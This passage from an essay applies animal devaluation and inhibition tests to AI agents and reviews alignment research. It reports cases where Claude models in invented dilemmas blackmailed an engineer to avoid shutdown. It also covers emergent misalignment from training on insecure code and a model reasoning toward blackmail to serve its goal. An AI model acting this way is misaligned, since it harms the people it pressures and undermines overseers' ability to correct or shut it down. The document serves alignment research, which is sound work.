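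The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers compared how many measurements each model took or how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests a stable trait, although all the tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, so the trait is one of effort rather than purpose. A model that has it may have no settled aims of its own, like an employee who works equally hard for every manager.

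They mention go/no-go, stop-signal and devaluation tests among the ways to study people, but did not adapt any of them. They explain that tests for people and animals usually run in real time and often rely on pictures or sounds. Arghal and colleagues did not run a devaluation test either.

One of their smaller experiments comes fairly close. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", the model did worse at the tower task. When they encouraged it to "really go for it", it did better, though still not as well as its skills allowed. A model that works less for a worthless result seems to meet the desire criterion. But the prompt made the whole task pointless, leaving no other worthwhile outcome for comparison. The model may simply have taken the remark as an instruction to be careless, much as a rat that feels ill may press every lever less.

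Nor would a failed devaluation test always reveal a habit that came from training. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, put habits into a language-model agent by hand so that its daily life would look more human. They collected 571 everyday habits from earlier research, each with a cue, and gave each agent a selection. When a cue appears, the agent weighs the habitual action against others that serve its current goal:

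drive towards an action = *g* × value for the current goal + (1 − *g*) × habit strength

The weight *g* falls when the agent is stressed, tired or mentally overloaded. Suppose reaching for stale crisps has a value of 0.1 and a habit strength of 0.8, while fetching an apple has a value of 0.9 and a habit strength of 0. With *g* at 0.6, the agent fetches the apple, which scores 0.54 against 0.38 for the crisps. If stress lowers *g* to 0.3, the agent reaches for the crisps, which now score 0.59 against 0.27 for the apple. An experimenter would find that habit has more influence under stress, but only because the designers programmed *g* to fall.

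### Good conduct that stays where the model learned it

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend, for example by being honest and refusing to do harm. Lindsey (2026) describes the plans of a research team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes on the team's behalf that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not the result of one experiment, but other research at Anthropic provides an example.

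Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, the model is working as an agent and reads in company emails that it is about to be shut down. It also finds evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible for the shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the bad behavior to a gap in training, since nearly all of the models' training in avoiding harm had consisted of chats with a user, without tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. The name seems to have been part of the context in which the model had learned to behave well, much as the training chamber was for Bouton's rats.

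Kutasov and colleagues tried the most obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas, with about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to do wrong. This reduced misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. They then had a model answer the same kind of dilemma with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. Its answers covered the ethics of the situation more fully, and training on the best of them reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. Nearly three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1 percent.

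However, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training, but the result closely fits the description of a context-bound disposition.

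A model can have a context-bound disposition to behave well and still misbehave in pursuit of a goal. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it could not do so once it was decommissioned, and that using the affair for blackmail would be the most effective way to prevent this. If the written reasoning reflects how the model chose, it chose blackmail as a means to its goal. But written reasoning is an incomplete guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

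### Lessons that spread

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training that looked less like the tests. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model has nothing to gain and no action to take. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations reduced misconduct as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better than the others in a wider audit.

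The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

Fiction also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

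Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The best evidence is the improvement from 15 to 3 percent, because both sets of examples involved similar dilemmas and showed the model doing the right thing. The conversations about advice differed from the dilemmas in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasons. Variety also seems to matter. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, although the tools were no use in those chats.

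Bad conduct can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained several models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material, which had the flaws without the bad intention. This is evidence against the explanation that further training of any kind erodes what a model learned from its alignment training. The models that did change seem to have learned something about what sort of assistant would hand over insecure code, as well as how to write it.

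Earlier training also affects what a model learns from a set of examples. In another experiment, Anthropic trained each model on one of two documents describing different values, then trained all the models on the same examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, the models expressed different values on subjects such as art, transport and politics, in line with the document each had been trained on. Models trained on a document but not on the cheese examples picked up its values less well. Shard theory also holds that early experience shapes what an agent learns later, but it is mainly about learning from reward, and these models learned from text.

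These broad effects are compatible with Lindsey's claim, which is only that alignment training often fails to spread. Lindsey made that claim almost seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so their methods had evidently not solved the problem within Anthropic.

A broad disposition also doesn't amount to unified goals. A model that gives harmful answers on many subjects may not be trying to achieve anything by them, just as a person can be rude everywhere without a plan. To test for unity, researchers would have to measure a tradeoff, such as how much of an assigned goal a model gives up to stay honest, and check whether it is the same in a chat as when the model works alone. The experiments on blackmail and flawed code measured how often models misbehaved, but not such tradeoffs. Kutasov and colleagues did find one sign of division. After training on the constitution,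 their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, as did Claude Opus 4.5.

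## What a devaluation or inhibition test can establish about an artificial agent

A rat that has learned to dislike its pellets still dislikes them during the test. A trained network may have nothing comparable, because the reward used to train it was a number in the training program and often never reached the network as an input. The online essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and is not the agent's own measure of how good an outcome is.

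Suppose researchers train a network to open boxes for coins, then freeze its weights and set the reward for a coin to zero. If the network doesn't receive its rewards as input, as the Sokoban and maze networks don't, it will open boxes as often as before, whether it plans its moves or only reacts to the sight of a box. The result therefore doesn't show how it chooses its moves.

### Three ways to make an outcome worthless

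A fair test has to change the outcome's value in a way that can affect the agent, for example by changing what it observes. The game could show a price beside each coin and then drop the price to zero. If prices varied during training, the agent had a chance to learn that they matter, but if the price display is new, an agent that ignores it may not have learned what it means, like the rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty.

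The experimenter can simply tell a language model that coins are now worthless. This tests whether the model can apply a statement to a response it learned by practice. But if the model stops opening boxes, it may only have interpreted the statement as an instruction to stop.

Separate training is closest to giving a rat an aversion. The researchers remove the boxes, offer the network coins directly and penalise it for taking them, then freeze the weights and bring the boxes back. But a network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it to refuse coins might also make it open fewer boxes of any kind, without inferring that opening a box leads to a coin. The researchers could detect this by including a second kind of box with a different prize.

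Researchers should switch off learning during the test. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulation that left learning on. An agent first spent between 100 and 2,000 trials choosing between pressing a lever, which earned 1 point half the time, and resting, which always earned 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing earned nothing, and resting earned an extra point half the time. The researchers measured how often the agent pressed at the end of those 750 trials. This shows how quickly new experience replaces old, but not whether the agent would press less before it had any new experience.

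### Withholding a response without a race

Inhibition tests are harder to apply to artificial agents than devaluation tests. Many agents choose one action at a time while the program waits for them, so they have no movement under way to cancel, and a stop-signal task could not measure a race between going and stopping. Researchers can still run a go/no-go test if doing nothing is one of the available actions. As with people, success would show that a current signal or instruction can override a practised response, but not whether that response had been a habit.

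A language model might also fail because its training rewarded it for always giving some answer. To check, researchers could borrow from the ice-cream task and include cues that the model practised not responding to but should now respond to. A general tendency to answer would help the model with those cues, whereas a habit of not responding would make it miss them.

The nearest equivalent of time pressure is a limit on computation, such as fewer passes through a recurrent network or less written reasoning before each action. An old response that appears only under a tight limit would be consistent with either a hidden habit or an unfinished search. The Sokoban network made hasty pushes because its search was unfinished.

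### What else could explain the result

Animal experimenters usually begin with a good idea of what the animal wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses, so an observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. A devaluation test on an artificial agent therefore needs more controls than one on a rat.

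| Result | Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps responding | It does not know which outcome the response earns | Test its knowledge of the outcomes separately |
| The agent keeps responding | The outcome has not lost its worth for the agent | Offer the outcome directly and see whether the agent takes it |
| The agent keeps responding | It did not use the instruction | Check that it follows a similar instruction in a task it has not practised |
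| The agent stops | It relies on a stored prediction of where the response leads | Change the route to the outcome instead of the outcome's worth |
| The agent stops | It has learned a rule, such as "never respond when an item has a cross over it" | Signal the loss of worth in a new way, and put crosses on irrelevant items |
| The agent stops | It is imitating text about such experiments | Ask other models to predict the result, or give an untrained copy the agent's history in words |

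The second row also applies to the snack experiments, in which some people who kept pressing probably still wanted the snack. The fourth row covers agents that use the successor representation. These agents also pass a devaluation test, so this control matters only to researchers who want to know whether the agent plans.

Imitation can also explain why an agent keeps responding. A language model trained on published descriptions of habit experiments, in which long practice makes rats persist, could produce the same pattern.

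### Separating training from imitation

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set out what evidence would show that a change in a machine corresponds to a particular process in people. They ask for three things:

- an identical copy that did not go through the same history, to show that the history caused the change
- tests that exclude explanations involving no human process, such as imitation of text
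- an experiment for which rival theories of the human process predict different results

One proposed test for imitation is to have models from other developers read what the subject will read and predict its response. If they predict the result correctly, the experiment cannot distinguish a real change of state from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored as anxious on a questionnaire after reading stories of trauma, and as less anxious after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the rise and fall in anxiety scores and the approximate size of each.

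A forecast has to be based on a text, so it can't test a change that training has made to the weights. For such changes, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the model as it was before training, given a description of the training history in words. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, a description was enough to produce the effect. If it doesn't, and the researchers have first shown in a separate task that the copy can use such a description, training probably did something more. Even then, this is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because reading about an experience may affect a model differently from training on it. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies that used a machine trained on text had run either test.

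They then design a devaluation experiment, which nobody has yet run, about compulsive behaviour. Two identical copies of a language-model agent earn rewards for responding to cues, one for a short time and the other for much longer. The researchers then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. They also test whether each copy knows which response earns which outcome. Finally, they silence the pathway that links cues directly to responses, meaning that they block its activity inside the network. The two readings of slips in obsessive-compulsive disorder, weak goal-directed control and excessive habit, predict different results:

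| Account | Brief or extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | Silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | The agent persists about equally after both | Impaired | It still persists |
| Excessive habit | It persists only after extended training | Intact | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Schulz and Scheuber give the silencing result the most weight. A language model might produce the first two results because it has read about habits, but silencing changes the network without changing the text it reads. They draw the lesson from research on learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, researchers could not tell whether the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, or whether passivity was the default and animals had to learn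 that they were in control. In 2005 Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they were ending shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which favoured the second explanation.

Researchers can use the silencing test only if they can tell an agent's habit components from its goal-directed ones, which is rarely possible in current networks because their internal representations are entangled. It is easier in an agent built to have both. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes a simulated agent of this kind and examines the roles of three parts of its framework by removing them. But a built-in division reveals more about the design than about what training produces. In an ordinary network, researchers must also identify the habit pathway by some means other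 than the test itself. If they tried many components and called whichever one restored sensitivity the habit pathway, the result would partly reflect the search.

### An invented example

Suppose a language-model agent is trained with rewards to press the left button for a coin when a blue lamp is on, and the right button for a gem when a red lamp is on. One copy earns 50 rewards and another earns 5,000. The researchers tell each copy that coins are now worthless, then show it each lamp 100 times without giving rewards. The figures below are invented.

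| Copy | Presses for gems, out of 100 | Presses for coins, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief training | 95 | 15 |
| Extended training | 96 | 70 |
| Told about the extended training but not trained | 93 | 18 |
| Extended training, pathway silenced | 92 | 21 |

Subtracting the rate for coins from the rate for gems gives a sensitivity to devaluation of 0.80 after brief training and 0.26 after extended training. Since the copies started out identical, the extra training caused the difference. When asked which prize a button earns, the copy with extended training is right 98 times out of 100, which rules out forgetting as the explanation. If it had been right only 55 times, which is close to guessing, the results would have matched neither account. The agent would have persisted only after extended training, as excessive habit predicts, but without being able to name the outcomes reliably.

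When the researchers offer this copy a free coin, it accepts 3 times out of 100, so it has evidently learned that coins are worthless. If it had accepted 60 times, it might have been pressing because coins still had value for it. Once the agent has passed both checks, the researchers can conclude that its pressing depends little on a coin's current value, which makes it a habit by the definition used for rats and people.

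The told copy presses for coins only 18 times, which suggests that the habit came from training and that a description was not enough to produce it. If it had pressed 70 times, the researchers could no longer claim that the agent shared a process with people who have habits. They could still say that the trained agent keeps pressing for something it would refuse, which may be all that someone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know.

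Silencing the pathway reduces presses for coins from 70 to 21 and barely affects presses for gems, so the pathway seems to cause the persistence. If presses for gems had also fallen, say to 30, the silencing might simply have damaged the agent. Without the silencing test, the researchers would still have good evidence of a habit but would not know whether a separate habit pathway produced it.

### Devaluing in one setting and testing in others

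All these controls concern one response in one setting. To test whether the agent has a unified goal, researchers could train it to earn coins in several settings, such as a game, a customer chat and a programming job. They would then make coins worthless in only one setting and measure responses in all.

If the agent stops working for coins everywhere, it probably has a single estimate of their worth. If it stops only in the game, it may value coins separately in each setting. It may also have reasonably concluded that the change applied only to the game, as when one shop stops accepting a voucher. The researchers could guard against this by stating that coins are worthless everywhere, or by making this clear during the separate training. Finally, the agent may dislike coins everywhere but still work for them in the chat out of habit, in which case it should refuse a free coin there.

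An agent could pass this test and still weigh coins against other things differently from place to place. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring coherence by how similar an agent's goal is across its decisions. One way to do this is to compare what the agent will pay in different settings. Suppose it will give up three coins for a gem in every setting. Researchers then halve what coins can buy, but tell the agent only in the game. If the agent has one set of priorities and can remember the change from one setting to the next, it should now give up six coins for a gem in the chat and the programming job as well.

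Even consistent results might not hold in an untested setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments. The paper assumes that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. Testing more varied settings can reduce the uncertainty but will not remove it.

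### Does adaptation include retraining?

A devaluation test measures whether behaviour changes when its consequences do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

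A mouse on the middle square of three illustrates the definition. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left.

chance of cheese if it goes right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

chance of cheese if it goes left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these chances swap. A mouse that finds this out and starts going left counts as an agent.

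The same method can show what the mouse values for its own sake. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side, it should aim the other way. If the experimenter also hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese would stop adjusting to the ice, while one that values the right-hand square itself would keep adjusting.

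A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, most agents trained by reward would adopt a new policy only if someone retrained them. On this account, the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. A commenter on *Discovering agents*, an online post about their paper, warns that readers may misunderstand this use of the word "agent".

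Whether the test should include retraining depends on what one wants to predict. A company deciding how to train its next model needs to know what training would produce under different rewards. Retraining is irrelevant to someone using the current model, who needs to know how it will behave if an outcome loses its value tomorrow.

Counting any kind of learning also removes the distinction between habit and goal-directed action. An overtrained rat presses a lever less once the lever again delivers pellets the rat now finds disgusting, so the rat would count as an agent even though its pressing was a habit. Kenton and colleagues also let their mouse learn about changes over repeated trials.

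MacDermott and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between adapting by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They also suggest measuring how quickly an agent adapts. A devaluation test without feedback prevents the agent from adapting through new experience of the response. Language models can adapt to an instruction while their weights stay fixed, so the term "frozen policy" describes them less well than it describes a maze-running network.

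### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Some researchers doubt that any such test measures a property of the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of goal-directedness only show how well an observer's model fits a system. One of their reasons is that a goal has no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or later. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding it, so wandering at random looks the same as searching.

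They also doubt that looking inside a network would help, since different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that whether a system has agency depends on the frame of reference used to judge it. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Whether a policy adapts also depends on the observer's standards. One observer may call it adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, while another may call it a fixed rule because it always responds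 to the same input in the same way.

One philosophical reply, from *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), is that if we cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, this is good evidence that it is one. Rajcic and Søgaard would answer that several such explanations may work equally well.

Experiments can decide between descriptions that fit the same behaviour. An experimenter can swap the cheese to find out whether a mouse wants any cheese or only one kind. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves reward undetermined "without intervention", and a devaluation test is an intervention. The observer chooses which outcome to devalue and what counts as a response, but does not control whether presses then fall from 95 to 15.

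The classifier experiment is also weaker than it looks, because two networks can compute the same thing with very different weights. A pattern that holds across networks may therefore be hard to find even if each one represents something like a goal. Researchers have had more success studying the activity of a single network, as when they steered the Sokoban player by editing its plans. Partly in response to such criticisms, Arghal and colleagues judged a model's moves against the map they decoded from its activity.

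Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Those assumptions matter more in tests of unity than in tests of outcome control. An observer could say that the shop manager has a single goal, profit at work and excitement at cards, but if goals can be defined this loosely, no experiment could show that an agent's goals are divided. Researchers can avoid this by listing the outcomes and settings before the test and asking only whether the agent trades those outcomes off against each other at the same rate in each setting. A different list might give a different answer, but other researchers could check either answer.
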